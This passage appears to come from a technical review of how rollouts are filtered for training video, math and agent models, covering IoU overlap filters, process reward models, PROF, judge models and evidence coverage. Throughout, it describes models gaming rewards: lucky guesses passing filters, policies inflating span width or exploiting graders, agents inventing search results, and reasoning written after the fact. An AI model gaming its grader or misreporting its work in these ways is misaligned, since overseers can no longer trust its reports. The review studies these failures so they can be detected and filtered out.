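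The second stage is GRPO on 1,667 open-ended questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Each question comes with an annotated time window that contains the evidence. The team first sampled several rollouts for every candidate question and dropped the question if all of them succeeded or all of them failed. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \text{IoU}.$$

A judge model compares the answer with the reference and sets $R_{\text{acc}}$ to 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout. The last term is the IoU (shared time divided by total time covered) between the span the model picked, from $t_s$ to $t_e$, and the annotated window, from $t'_s$ to $t'_e$.

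Because the terms are added together, a right answer with a span in the wrong place scores 2 out of 3, the same as a wrong answer with a perfect span. So this stage still rewards lucky guesses, though less than grounded answers, and GRPO reinforces a lucky guess whenever the rest of its group did worse.

The third stage used 15,353 rollouts, each with a correct answer and an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.3. The team ran SFT on them for about 1,600 steps, starting from the best checkpoint of the reinforcement-learning stage. In their view, requiring both conditions selects real successes "rather than reward hacking or lucky guesses". They do not report how many rollouts they started with, how many correct answers the overlap rule rejected, or how many of the kept rollouts a person would call grounded.

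The paper and its supplement define the overlap for a single span, but neither specifies which span counts when the model crops more than once. In one of their examples, the model looks at seconds 297 to 305, fails to find what it needs, and then finds a US flag between 344 and 372. This rollout can pass if the last crop counts, but if the first one counts, the filter discards a good example of self-correction. If the best one counts, a model can improve its chances by cropping in many places.

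### What a threshold of 0.3 lets through

Suppose an event runs from second 800 to second 820 of a 1,688-second video, the average length in VideoSIAH-Eval. The table shows how several spans would fare, along with their recall, the share of the event that each span covers.

| Span picked (seconds) | Overlap | Total covered | IoU | Recall | Passes at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790–825 | 20 s | 35 s | 0.57 | 1.00 | Yes |
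| 812–840 | 8 s | 40 s | 0.20 | 0.40 | No |
| 780–846 | 20 s | 66 s | 0.30 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 780–850 | 20 s | 70 s | 0.29 | 1.00 | No |
| 806–812 | 6 s | 20 s | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0–1,688 | 20 s | 1,688 s | 0.01 | 1.00 | No |

The first span starts ten seconds before the event and ends five seconds after it, and passes easily. The second covers only the last eight seconds of the event and fails, although those seconds may well contain the answer.

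A span that encloses the whole event has an IoU equal to the event's length divided by its own. It passes as long as it is no more than $1/0.3\approx 3.3$ times as long as the event, or 67 seconds here. A span that lies inside the event passes if it covers at least 30% of it, or six seconds. If a span has the same length $L$ as the event but starts $d$ seconds too early or too late, the overlap is $L-d$ and the total is $L+d$, so it passes when

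$$\frac{L-d}{L+d}\ge 0.3,\qquad\text{that is, when } d\le \frac{0.7}{1.3}\,L\approx 0.54\,L.$$

For the 20-second event, the largest permitted error is 10.8 seconds in either direction.

A randomly placed 20-second span passes about 1.3% of the time, because it can start anywhere from second 0 to second 1,668 and passes only if it starts within a particular 21.5-second range. The chance rises to 2.9% for a 67-second span, the longest that can pass. Five random 20-second crops would include a passing one about 6% of the time, so a rule that scored the best crop would be several times easier to pass by luck than one that scored the last.

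To pass the filter, a lucky guess must also get the answer right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly about 12.7% of the time without seeing the video. A model that did the same and placed a 20-second span at random would pass both checks about once in 600 attempts, so the filter removes almost all guesses of this kind.

But models do not place spans at random, and not all events are short. A model can infer where to look from a question about how a video ends. The model crops a span of 232 seconds in a sample trace that Yang and colleagues print to illustrate their training data. If an event of that length sat in the same place in a 1,688-second video, a random span of equal length would pass 17% of the time, and a random span of the longest permitted length, 773 seconds, would pass 59% of the time. Once an event fills 30% of the video, a model can pass by selecting the whole video. The same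 threshold is therefore much easier to meet for long events than for short ones, and lucky passes in a corpus that mixes the two will be concentrated among the long ones.

### Recall and IoU as rewards

Recall never falls when a span gets wider. A span covering the whole video always has a recall of 1, as the last row of the table shows, so a policy rewarded for recall can get the full reward without locating the event. IoU's denominator also includes the time the span covers outside the event, so needless width lowers the score.

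Yang and colleagues tried both as the overlap term in reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting models on Charades-STA, a dataset of short clips of household activities. Given a clip and a description, a model must find the moment that matches the description.

| Overlap reward | IoU ≥ 0.3 | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.7 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 19.9% | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| Recall | 32.0% | 20.4% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
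| IoU | 41.0% | 25.8% | 11.7% | 27.2% |

Rewarding recall was barely better than using no overlap reward. The recall score also levelled off during training, which the team takes as a sign that the policy was widening its spans. That explanation fits, but they do not report span lengths, which would have settled it. The test also favours the IoU reward, since it measures the quantity that this reward trains.

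LongVT's absolute numbers are low. *VideoTemp-o3* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean IoU of 38.5% on the same dataset for the base model, before any of this training. The two papers use different prompts and frame sampling, so the comparison is rough. LongVT's figures are useful for ranking the three rewards, but they are a poor guide to how well a model of this size can locate events.

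### What the re-training changed

The last stage of LongVT raised the average score from 46.6 to 47.7.

| Benchmark | After GRPO | After re-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME, with subtitles | 66.1 | 67.0 | +0.9 |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 37.7 | 35.7 | −2.0 |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 42.3 | 43.7 | +1.4 |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 56.3 | 56.7 | +0.4 |
| LVBench | 41.4 | 41.3 | −0.1 |
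| VideoSIAH-Eval | 35.9 | 42.0 | +6.1 |
| Average | 46.6 | 47.7 | +1.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from VideoSIAH-Eval. The average of the other five scores goes from 48.8 to 48.9. The team built VideoSIAH-Eval together with the training questions, so the re-trained model improved mainly on questions that resemble the ones it was trained on. The benchmark has 652 questions, so a gain of 6.1 points is probably not noise. The smaller changes could be noise, since the comprehension and perception splits of VideoMMMU have 300 questions each and a two-point change on either is six questions.

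Yang and colleagues compared four models: one trained with SFT only, one with reinforcement learning only, one with both, and one with all three stages. They did not re-train a model on correct rollouts without the overlap condition, so the gain from re-training cannot be credited to that condition. It could equally come from imitating correct answers of any kind, from more practice with the tool, or from 1,600 further training steps at a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement-learning stage. A direct test would train a model in the same way on 15,353 rollouts drawn at random from all the correct ones and compare the results.

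The closest evidence for filtering by overlap comes from Liu and colleagues, who used overlap as a reward. When they removed that reward from their video model, its accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points on four benchmarks. This suggests that training a model to find the right moment helps it answer correctly, at least a little. Filtering by overlap may not have the same effect, because a reward acts on every rollout, while a filter only selects which successful rollouts the model is re-trained on.

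### What overlap cannot show

#### Whether the answer depended on the clip

A model can crop the right moment after it has already decided on its answer. In the 232-second example, the model is asked what a man holds in his arms while he presents a series of holiday snacks. The frames from its first skim are enough for it to write, before any crop, that he is holding a small white dog. It then crops the snack scene, confirms the dog and answers correctly. Yang and colleagues present this trace as representative of the data for both SFT stages.

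In another example, the clip clearly mattered. Asked about the colour of a basin, the model first chooses pink, then crops the laundry scene, which shows a blue basin, and changes its answer. An overlap filter does not distinguish this kind of rollout from one in which the clip made no difference.

To tell them apart, developers need to see how the answer responds when the evidence changes, as in the counterfactual tests described later. *Towards Sparse Video Understanding and Reasoning* (2026) uses a related idea, rewarding the model after each batch of new frames for any increase in the log-odds of the correct option over the most likely wrong option. This reward doesn't require an annotated time window.

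Liu and colleagues use a simpler check when they prepare data for SFT. A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes a segment and then answers the question from that segment alone. If the answer is wrong, it gets one more try to find a better segment. This check establishes that the clip contains enough information to answer, but not that a model with access to the whole video used the clip, and a strong model may not need to. When they replaced full videos with the annotated segments, three smaller models answered more accurately, especially on long videos, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well either way.

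A model can also answer correctly but give the wrong span. On VideoTemp-Bench, a benchmark from the same paper, VideoChat-R1-7B correctly answered 87.6% of the questions about videos of three to ten minutes, with a mean IoU of only 6.7%. With a mean that low, at most 22% of its spans can have reached the IoU of 0.3 that LongVT's filter requires. So on at least 65% of the questions, or about three-quarters of those it answered correctly, it gave a right answer with a span the filter would reject. Some of these answers were presumably guesses. For others, the model may have seen the evidence in the sampled frames but been unable to state when it occurred. Overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the filter discards both.

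#### Whether the annotation is right

LongVT's annotated windows came from a pipeline. A program cut each video into scenes and merged neighbouring segments shorter than ten seconds. One model described each segment, questions came from the descriptions, and another model checked the answers against the video. People looked at a small set of failures to improve the prompts but did not check every window in the training data.

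Suppose such a window covers a 60-second scene in which the decisive action takes five seconds. A model that crops exactly those five seconds has an IoU of 0.08 and fails, while one that crops 18 seconds elsewhere in the scene has an IoU of 0.3 and passes without having seen the action. A model can also fail because the window is mistimed. If the annotated window for a 20-second event is 11 seconds late, a model that crops the event exactly fails.

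Liu and colleagues say that existing annotations are often coarse and misaligned. To check them, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate each event again and kept an example only if the new span overlapped the original annotation with an IoU above 0.5. This check removes many careless labels, but not those where the annotator and the model make the same mistake. For the reinforcement-learning data, they also had people verify the annotations.

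#### Whether only one moment holds the evidence

Yang and colleagues open their paper by asking which foot a French player used for the volley that equalised the score in a football match. A broadcast would normally show that goal live and then again in replays. A replay contains the evidence needed to answer the question, perhaps from a better angle, but a model that selects it gets no overlap with a window around the live goal. The same problem arises with anything that stays in view for long, such as the white dog, or that reappears, such as a title card.

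For their reinforcement-learning data, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to mark every valid interval where possible, so that a model would not lose reward for finding a different one. This is a reasonable fix, but it takes a lot of work for long videos and makes lucky passes more likely. With three separate 20-second windows in a 1,688-second video, a random span of the same length would match one of them about 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a single window.

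### Overlap in other video systems

Most video systems that use overlap include it in the reward. *Thinking With Videos* (2026), for example, includes the IoU of the predicted time range in its accuracy reward, and also rewards format and tool use. LongVT's developers tried a tool reward too, but dropped it because it made little difference. Several teams have found that plain IoU still allows poor behaviour, though they mean different kinds of behaviour.

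One weakness appears when the event fills much of the video. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, give the case of a 30-second video in which the event lasts from beginning to end. A prediction of 10 to 25 seconds gets both boundaries wrong and still has an IoU of 0.5. Their reward multiplies the IoU by two factors that shrink as the start and end times move away from the true ones, relative to the video's length $t$:

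$$r=\text{IoU}\cdot\Big(1-\frac{|t_s-t'_s|}{t}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{|t_e-t'_e|}{t}\Big).$$

In the example this gives $0.5\times 0.67\times 0.83=0.28$, which would fall just below LongVT's threshold. The correction has almost no effect in a long video. It lowers the score for the span of 812 to 840 seconds in the table above by only 2%, because errors of 12 and 20 seconds are tiny relative to the video's length of 1,688 seconds.

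#### A penalty for arbitrary spans

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can exploit an IoU reward by picking spans arbitrarily, because IoU is never negative and an arbitrary span sometimes overlaps the right moment. They therefore subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever the IoU is below 0.1. A random 20-second span in the example video would receive 0.009 on average under plain IoU and about −0.09 with the penalty. Since GRPO compares rollouts within a group, the penalty has no effect when every span in the group has an IoU below 0.1. When only some do, it widens the gap between their rewards and those of the other spans.

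They trained their model with the penalty, with plain IoU, and with no overlap reward.

| Overlap reward | VideoMMMU | VideoMME | LVBench | ReXTime accuracy | ReXTime mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with penalty | 53.2 | 64.5 | 43.0 | 74.4 | 29.5 |
| Plain IoU | 44.2 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 73.6 | 23.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 63.3 | 41.7 | 73.7 | 26.2 |

Plain IoU did worse than no overlap reward on every measure except VideoMME, and it even made the model worse at locating events. The team calls this reward hacking, but their training curves look more like those of a policy that failed to learn from the reward than one that found a way to cheat it. When a policy exploits a reward, the reward should rise. Under plain IoU, the overlap reward stayed roughly flat, the total reward declined, and more outputs broke the required format.

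The result also conflicts with LongVT's, where plain IoU clearly improved the model's ability to locate events. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they used different training data and SFT stages, and each reports a single run per setting. Whether plain IoU works probably depends on the rest of the setup.

#### Policies that start from the beginning of the video

*Beyond Scalar IoU* (Cho, Jhoo and Kim, 2026) points out that two spans with the same IoU can cover different parts of an event. For the event between 800 and 820 seconds, a span covering the first half and one covering the second half both score 0.5. If most rollouts in a group find the first half, the rarer ones that find the second half carry information that plain IoU does not capture.

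Their method, SUTURE, gives more weight to the parts of the event that few rollouts cover. If $C(t)$ is the share of rollouts whose span includes moment $t$, that moment receives a weight proportional to

$$1+a\,\big(1-2C(t)\big),$$

where $a$ grows with the disagreement among the rollouts and never falls below 0.3. Moments that no rollout covers keep the neutral value of 1 in this formula. The weights are then scaled so that they average 1 over the event.

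Suppose six of eight rollouts pick the first half of the event and two pick the second. $C$ is then 0.75 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. The average IoU between pairs of rollouts is 0.57, so $a$ is $1 - 0.57 = 0.43$. The two halves get weights of 0.79 and 1.21, and the rewards become 0.39 for the common span and 0.61 for the rare one. The group changes only the weights within the annotated event, and the annotation still determines what counts as correct.

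Averaged over two benchmarks, the mean IoU was 54.8% with plain IoU and 59.2% with SUTURE. The share of spans with an IoU above 0.7 rose from 37.2% to 44.1%.

Cho and colleagues also examined the first time span each model mentioned in its reasoning. Policies trained with plain IoU tended to mention moments too close to the start of the video. This did little harm when the event was at the start, but for later events their first span missed the target more often than SUTURE's. In some examples, the model partly corrected the error in its final answer. The researchers describe this as anchoring and do not claim that the policy was exploiting the reward.

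Anchoring weakens an overlap filter in two ways. If a model habitually looks at the opening of a video and the event happens to be there, it will pass more often than the 1.3% calculation suggests, partly by luck. A filter that scores only the final span also keeps the whole rollout when a model starts in the wrong place and recovers. SFT then teaches the model the false start too, unless the developers exclude the early turns from the training loss, as Liu and colleagues do.

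## Grading the reasoning steps and the evidence

Most tasks come without an annotated time span, so a process filter has to grade the reasoning itself or the evidence that the policy collected. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a filter must catch. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the model must find the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model correctly answered two, but it began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the other two. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result were unjustified.

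### Wrong steps behind right answers

A process reward model scores each step based on the problem and all the steps so far. Line breaks often separate the steps. The filter combines the step scores into one score per solution, then keeps the solutions that score highest or above a threshold.

The idea goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which compared training on final answers with training on steps, using GSM8K word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. For each trained model, people read solutions that reached the correct final answer, covering 200 problems, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and picked one, either by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

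| Training data | How they picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model's own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
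| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with an outcome filter trains a model on its own solutions that reach the correct final answer. It almost matched training on human-written solutions in final-answer accuracy, but the resulting model made far more errors in the steps leading to those answers. In these runs, the researchers did not reuse samples from early rounds, because many contained reasoning errors they did not want the model to copy.

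Using a reward model trained only on final answers also led to fewer wrong steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. This surprised the team, who warn that it may be specific to GSM8K.

The human labels are noisy too. The 19.8% figure is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

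A more recent benchmark, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), reports that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) had very low reasoning scores. These scores depend largely on how many steps of a reference solution the model covered, so a valid but unusual solution can also score low.

### Combining the step scores

Suppose two solutions have three steps each, and both end in the right answer.

| Solution | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last |
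|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

A ranks higher by the mean or the last score, while B ranks higher by the minimum or the product. If A's second step is false, its conclusion does not follow, and the filter should rank B higher. But if the process reward model misjudged an unusual but valid step, the filter should rank A higher. The minimum is therefore suitable when the process reward model is accurate, and the mean limits the effect of its errors when it is sometimes wrong.

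A solution's length also affects its combined score. If nine trivial steps score 1 and one false step scores 0, the mean is 0.9, so padding can hide a fatal error. Multiplying the step scores instead penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 give 0.73, even though every step of the longer solution scored higher.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how developers labelled the training steps. The minimum and the product worked better when the labels came from people or a judge model. The last step's score worked better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, which measure how often new continuations from a given step reach the right answer. These findings come from choosing the best of several solutions when the answer is unknown. In a filter,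 the verifier has already checked the answer, so the last score of a Monte Carlo model adds little.

According to the same paper, process reward models tend not to penalize flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. This is a serious weakness for a process filter, because every solution it receives from the outcome filter has a correct answer.

### PROF

Ye's team built a filter called PROF (Process Consistency Filter), which works during reinforcement learning instead of on a finished corpus. The policy writes $n$ solutions to each problem, a verifier marks the answers, and a process reward model scores the steps. A correct solution with $H$ steps and step scores $s_1,\dots,s_H$ then receives the score

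$$c=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}s_h-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[H=1\text{ or }H\ge 30].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty moves solutions with only one step or at least 30 to the bottom of the ranking.

PROF ranks correct and incorrect solutions separately. It keeps $m$ in total, as close as possible to half correct and half incorrect, and takes the correct ones with the highest step scores. Of its two variants, PROF-POS picks the incorrect ones at random, while PROF-BOTH is meant to keep those with weak steps and drop those whose steps look sound. GRPO then trains on the $m$ solutions with the ordinary outcome reward, so the step scores affect which solutions the policy learns from but not how much reward each one receives.

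In the main runs, $n$ was 8 and $m$ was 4. If five solutions are correct, PROF keeps the best two, but if only one or two are correct, it keeps them regardless of their scores. The filter therefore does not remove flawed successes on the hardest training problems, where Rao's team found them most common.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
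|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with step scores added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF-POS | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF-BOTH | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward was worse than ignoring them, since a policy trained against a grader can learn to get high scores instead of solving the task. PROF usually beat GRPO by one to three points, but PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO on the Llama model. In these runs, PROF sampled eight solutions per problem, compared with four for plain GRPO. Ye and colleagues report that PROF led by almost two points in a separate comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, where both methods used equal compute.

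One experiment with PROF is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. RAFT++, a method that trains only on correct solutions, averaged 35.3 with four samples per problem and 37.8 with eight. Using PROF to cut the eight samples to four raised the average to 39.3, so training on fewer, better-supported solutions beat training on all the correct ones.

#### How much flawed reasoning PROF removed

Ye's team had Claude check 2,000 samples that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced before any reinforcement learning. Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the solutions with correct answers. Dropping the half of these solutions with the lower step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed 50%, so the step scores helped modestly. About 18% of the kept solutions were still flawed.

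Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test solutions from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. If the two sets of problems are comparable, most of the drop from 26% happened without the filter. This agrees better with Wen's finding that reinforcement learning reduces flawed reasoning behind correct answers than with the steady 30% that Ding's team measured.

The researchers also compared ways of combining the scores. The mean gave an average accuracy of 51.7%, the minimum 50.9% and the sum 50.6%. They say the mean did best because it is less affected by a single low score and neither favours nor penalises long solutions. The evidence for the mean over the minimum is weak, though. The mean was 5.0 points ahead on the AMC 2023 exam but 3.3 points behind on AIME 2024, and both have few questions.

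### Judges that read the whole rollout

An agent's rollout contains reasoning, tool calls and tool results, so a judge model can compare what the agent wrote with what the tools returned. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and agent work, describes several checks of this kind for tool-use data. Rollouts from reinforcement-learning tasks had to earn the full reward before entering the SFT data, and the developers kept at most three per task.

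A program first checked each rollout's structure. Every assistant turn needed some reasoning, every call had to name a known tool with valid arguments, and each call needed exactly one response. A judge then checked that the agent had followed its instructions, that the facts it reported came from tool outputs, and that its reasoning matched its actions. If an agent correctly reports that a customer paid on 3 March, but no tool returned that date, an outcome filter keeps the rollout, while the check on facts should reject it. The check on reasoning should catch an agent that reasons about looking up an order and then issues a refund.

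Another grader rejected rollouts with pasted raw output or useless and repeated calls. The developers also checked that each rollout had earned its reward by completing the task. They screened the tasks too, requiring that the expected answer could not be guessed from the prompt alone and that an agent could not pass by leaving the environment unchanged. This screening removes some lucky guesses before any judge has to recognise them.

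*OffSeeker* (2026) applies similar checks to search agents. After confirming the answer, a judge looks for search results the agent invented, plausible reasoning with faulty logic, and assumptions the agent kept despite contrary evidence.

These judges can check that the evidence appears in the rollout and agrees with the answer but, like an overlap filter, not that the answer depended on it. Some of the Beam data has a related problem, because Reflection AI had reasoning written afterwards for open-source rollouts that lacked it, and graded that reasoning for causal consistency. Reasoning written to fit a known action can pass this test without being the reason for the action, as with the backward reasoning in STaR.

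Correctness and grounding also need separate measurements. *AgentLTL* (2026) sorts answers into four groups by whether they are correct and whether the rollout supports them. When it tests grounding as a way to find wrong answers, it counts a correct but ungrounded answer as a false alarm, but a filter on training data should catch that answer. A grader's published precision may therefore understate or overstate its value as a filter, depending on what its developers counted as an error.

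#### A direct test of filtered training data

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, made for agents the comparison that was missing for LongVT, between filtered rollouts and random correct ones. They ran several strong models on three existing collections of agent tasks and gathered about 20,000 rollouts. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then graded every turn against a rubric written for the task. With goal alignment $g$, efficiency $e$, use of information $i$ and verification of results $v$, all between 0 and 1, a turn's score was

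$$s=g\,(0.4\,e+0.4\,i+0.2\,v).$$

Each rollout's score was the mean of its turn scores. The researchers took the 5,000 highest-scoring rollouts with a correct outcome and a score of at least 0.65. They trained three Qwen3 models on these, and the same models on 5,000 random rollouts with a correct outcome.

| Model | Tasks passed, random data | Tasks passed, filtered data | Task score, random data | Task score, filtered data |
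|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 44 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 | 73 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 | 86 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

A task counts as passed if the model passes it at least once in three attempts. The paper gives no unit for "tasks passed", but the numbers must be counts out of 229 tasks. If the largest model's 86 were a percentage, that model would rank above Claude Opus 4.7, which led the main ranking with 76.4% and a much higher task score.

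The pass counts overstate the filter's benefit, because a pass required a process score of at least 0.60 from the same kind of grader that had selected the data. However, the task score, which excludes the process grade, also rose by 0.08 to 0.09 in all three models. This is good evidence that filtering on process can improve SFT more than filtering on correct outcomes alone. It does not show that removing lucky successes caused the improvement, because the filter may also have favoured certain tasks or rollouts from the best of the strong models, and it selected for efficiency as much as for the use of evidence.

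In one example, an agent completed its task perfectly but spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches, and its process score was 0.38. Wu and colleagues call this a lucky pass. But an agent can still find the evidence after a long detour, so filtering by process score discards some grounded successes for being slow.

Rollouts with serious faults can also pass under this formula. An agent that never verifies anything can score 0.8 on every turn. If it makes up a result in one turn out of twenty and that turn scores 0, its mean is still 0.76, well above the threshold.

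#### How good the judge has to be

The judge's scores in this study correlated at 0.91 with the average of human scores. Scores from four judge models given identical rollouts correlated with each other at 0.81 on average. The researchers conclude that the rubrics affect the scores more than the choice of judge does. High agreement suggests that random error is small, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all the judges make.

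A grader does not have to be better at the task than the policy. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a rubric-based grader for software agents. The grader solved 43% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, while the policy solved 48%. The paper concludes that the weaker model can still guide rollout selection, because checking work against a rubric is easier than doing the work, especially when the grader has reference information that the policy lacks.

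### Checking the evidence a search agent found

Developers can sometimes check the evidence a search agent finds against a list of the facts the question depends on. Many training questions come from a program that links facts into a chain and then disguises the names. Those facts are therefore available when the program generates the question, but developers usually keep only the question and answer.

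Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, keep the facts as well. One question asks which academic journal published a piece of research on African literature, and gives a concert tour, a film and the word "polyphony" as clues. It comes with seven claims, including that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012, that the film *Lincoln* came out in 2012, and that Ken Walibora published in *Research in African Literatures*. A judge model finds the earliest search result that explicitly supports each claim, ignoring the agent's own inferences. Coverage is the share of claims with support.

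A model might guess this journal from the words "African literature" in the question. The rollout's coverage would then be zero, and a filter could reject it even though the answer is right.

But an agent can have low coverage without guessing. It might search for "polyphony" straight away and find the article, which supports the three claims about the author and the research. The agent would then have no reason to look up the tour or the film, so its coverage would be 3 out of 7, or 43%.

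Coverage this low seems to be normal. The researchers sampled eight rollouts for each of 320 questions, and median coverage was 42% for correct rollouts and 26% for incorrect ones. A filter that required coverage of at least half the claims would discard most of the correct rollouts. Some of those would be guesses, some would have taken a shorter route, and in others the model may have known a fact without looking it up.

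The judge's errors also accumulate across claims. People checked its decisions about whether 67 claims from ten rollouts had support, and found 91% of them correct. If the errors are independent, the judge would get all seven claims in the example right only about half the time. A filter that requires every claim to have support would therefore reject many good rollouts just because of the judge's mistakes.

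Luo and colleagues use coverage to reward individual search steps, not to filter rollouts, so their results are only indirect evidence for a filter. Each claim earns credit in the turn where its evidence first appears. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 45.9% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 34.8% under plain GRPO. Under plain GRPO, the number of searches fell sharply during training and coverage did not rise consistently, while the model trained with the evidence reward kept searching for longer. But doubling the weight of the step reward lowered the GAIA score to 37.2%, which the team attributes to the model gathering evidence at the expense of composing an answer.

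### Agreement among samples

A filter that uses less compute compares several rollouts for the same question. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used this filter with four samples per question to guard against lucky guesses.

On a multiple-choice question, every sample that passes the answer check has the same answer, so checking whether those samples agree adds no information. The agreement check is useful if it also counts the rejected samples, because it then measures the pass rate. It can also help with outputs such as coordinates, where several different answers may be close enough to pass.

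The table shows what happens if a filter requires all four samples to be right on three hypothetical types of four-option question.

| How the policy answers | One sample is right | All four are right |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90% | 66% |
| Random guess | 25% | 0.4% |
| Shortcut that usually works | 95% | 81% |

The filter removes almost all random guesses. But it keeps the shortcut more often than the sound reasoning, because it selects for consistency and the shortcut is more consistent. All four samples come from the same policy and the same prompt. If that policy has learned that the mug in such pictures is nearly always to the left of the plate, it will tend to answer "left" without using the image, however many samples are drawn.

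Agreement among samples may indicate that an answer is stable, but Uesato's experiments show that it can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, the most common answer among 96 samples was wrong on 41.5% of the problems. After fine-tuning on correct samples, the most common answer was right more often, but when it was right, about a fifth of the solutions still contained a reasoning mistake.

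Sampling from different models can help because they are less likely to make the same mistakes, although models trained on similar data may still do so. Changing the question is a stronger test. For example, semantic parsing researchers required each program to be right about four different images.

### Selecting on a grader that makes mistakes

Every filter in this section ranks or rejects rollouts by an imperfect score. A rollout can score high because it is good or because the grader overrated it. If the grader consistently misses some type of flaw, stricter selection increases the share of overrated rollouts among those kept.

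Suppose a grader scores the reasoning in 1,000 rollouts that reached the correct answer. In 700 of them the reasoning is sound, and the scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Another 250 have visible flaws, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The last 50 contain a plausible-looking mistake that the grader misses, and their scores fall between 0.95 and 1.

| Minimum score | Sound rollouts kept | Flawed rollouts kept | Flawed share |
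|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 144 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 280 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 140 | 50 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 50 | 42% |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes mostly rollouts with visible flaws. Above 0.8, none of those remain, and each increase removes sound rollouts while keeping every flawed one that looks polished. The strictest filter produces worse data than no filter. If the grader's errors were purely random, stricter selection would still improve the data, though by less than one would expect from the scores.

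Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in accuracy. They trained on four solutions per problem, chosen from a pool of 4, 8, 12 or 16. When half of 16 solutions are correct, PROF keeps only the top two of the eight correct ones. Accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew. PROF-POS, which uses the step scores only on correct solutions, held up until the pool reached 12. The team attributes the decline to too much influence from an imperfect process reward model. A loss of variety among the kept solutions could also have contributed.

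Repeated rounds of filtering and re-training can compound a grader's errors. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of sound rollouts and 90% of rollouts with a polished mistake, and each new policy reproduces the mix of data it was trained on. The odds of the mistake then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in every round. A mistake in 5% of rollouts would be in 15% after three rounds and 29% after five. The grader's average score would also rise, so developers who watched only that score would think the policy was steadily improving.

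Reflection AI found a comparable rule useful for predicting reinforcement learning. In its model, a behaviour spreads if it is rewarded more than the alternatives and declines if it is rewarded less. The model predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or decline under different reward functions, using measurements from the start of training and one constant fitted on an earlier run.

This damage doesn't always occur, at least over a few rounds on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues ran up to five rounds in which a process reward model chose the best of 96 candidates at every step. People then found mistakes in the reasoning behind 3.8% of the correct answers, compared with 3.5% without those rounds, a difference well within the noise. The team kept the same reward model throughout, after preliminary experiments showed no significant benefit from retraining it. The problems were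 grade-school arithmetic, which may leave less room for convincing mistakes.

Developers can limit the number of rounds, as *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* did by stopping after one, or add a grader with different weaknesses. When Reflection AI generated professional office tasks, it used models from the same family to write and approve them. It therefore had a model from another family vote three times on each approved task, and only about 42% passed. Some of those rejections may have been wrong, and the figure is for tasks rather than rollouts, but a rollout filter whose judge comes from the policy's own model family also risks missing flaws that another model would catch.

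## Detecting shortcuts behind plausible reasoning

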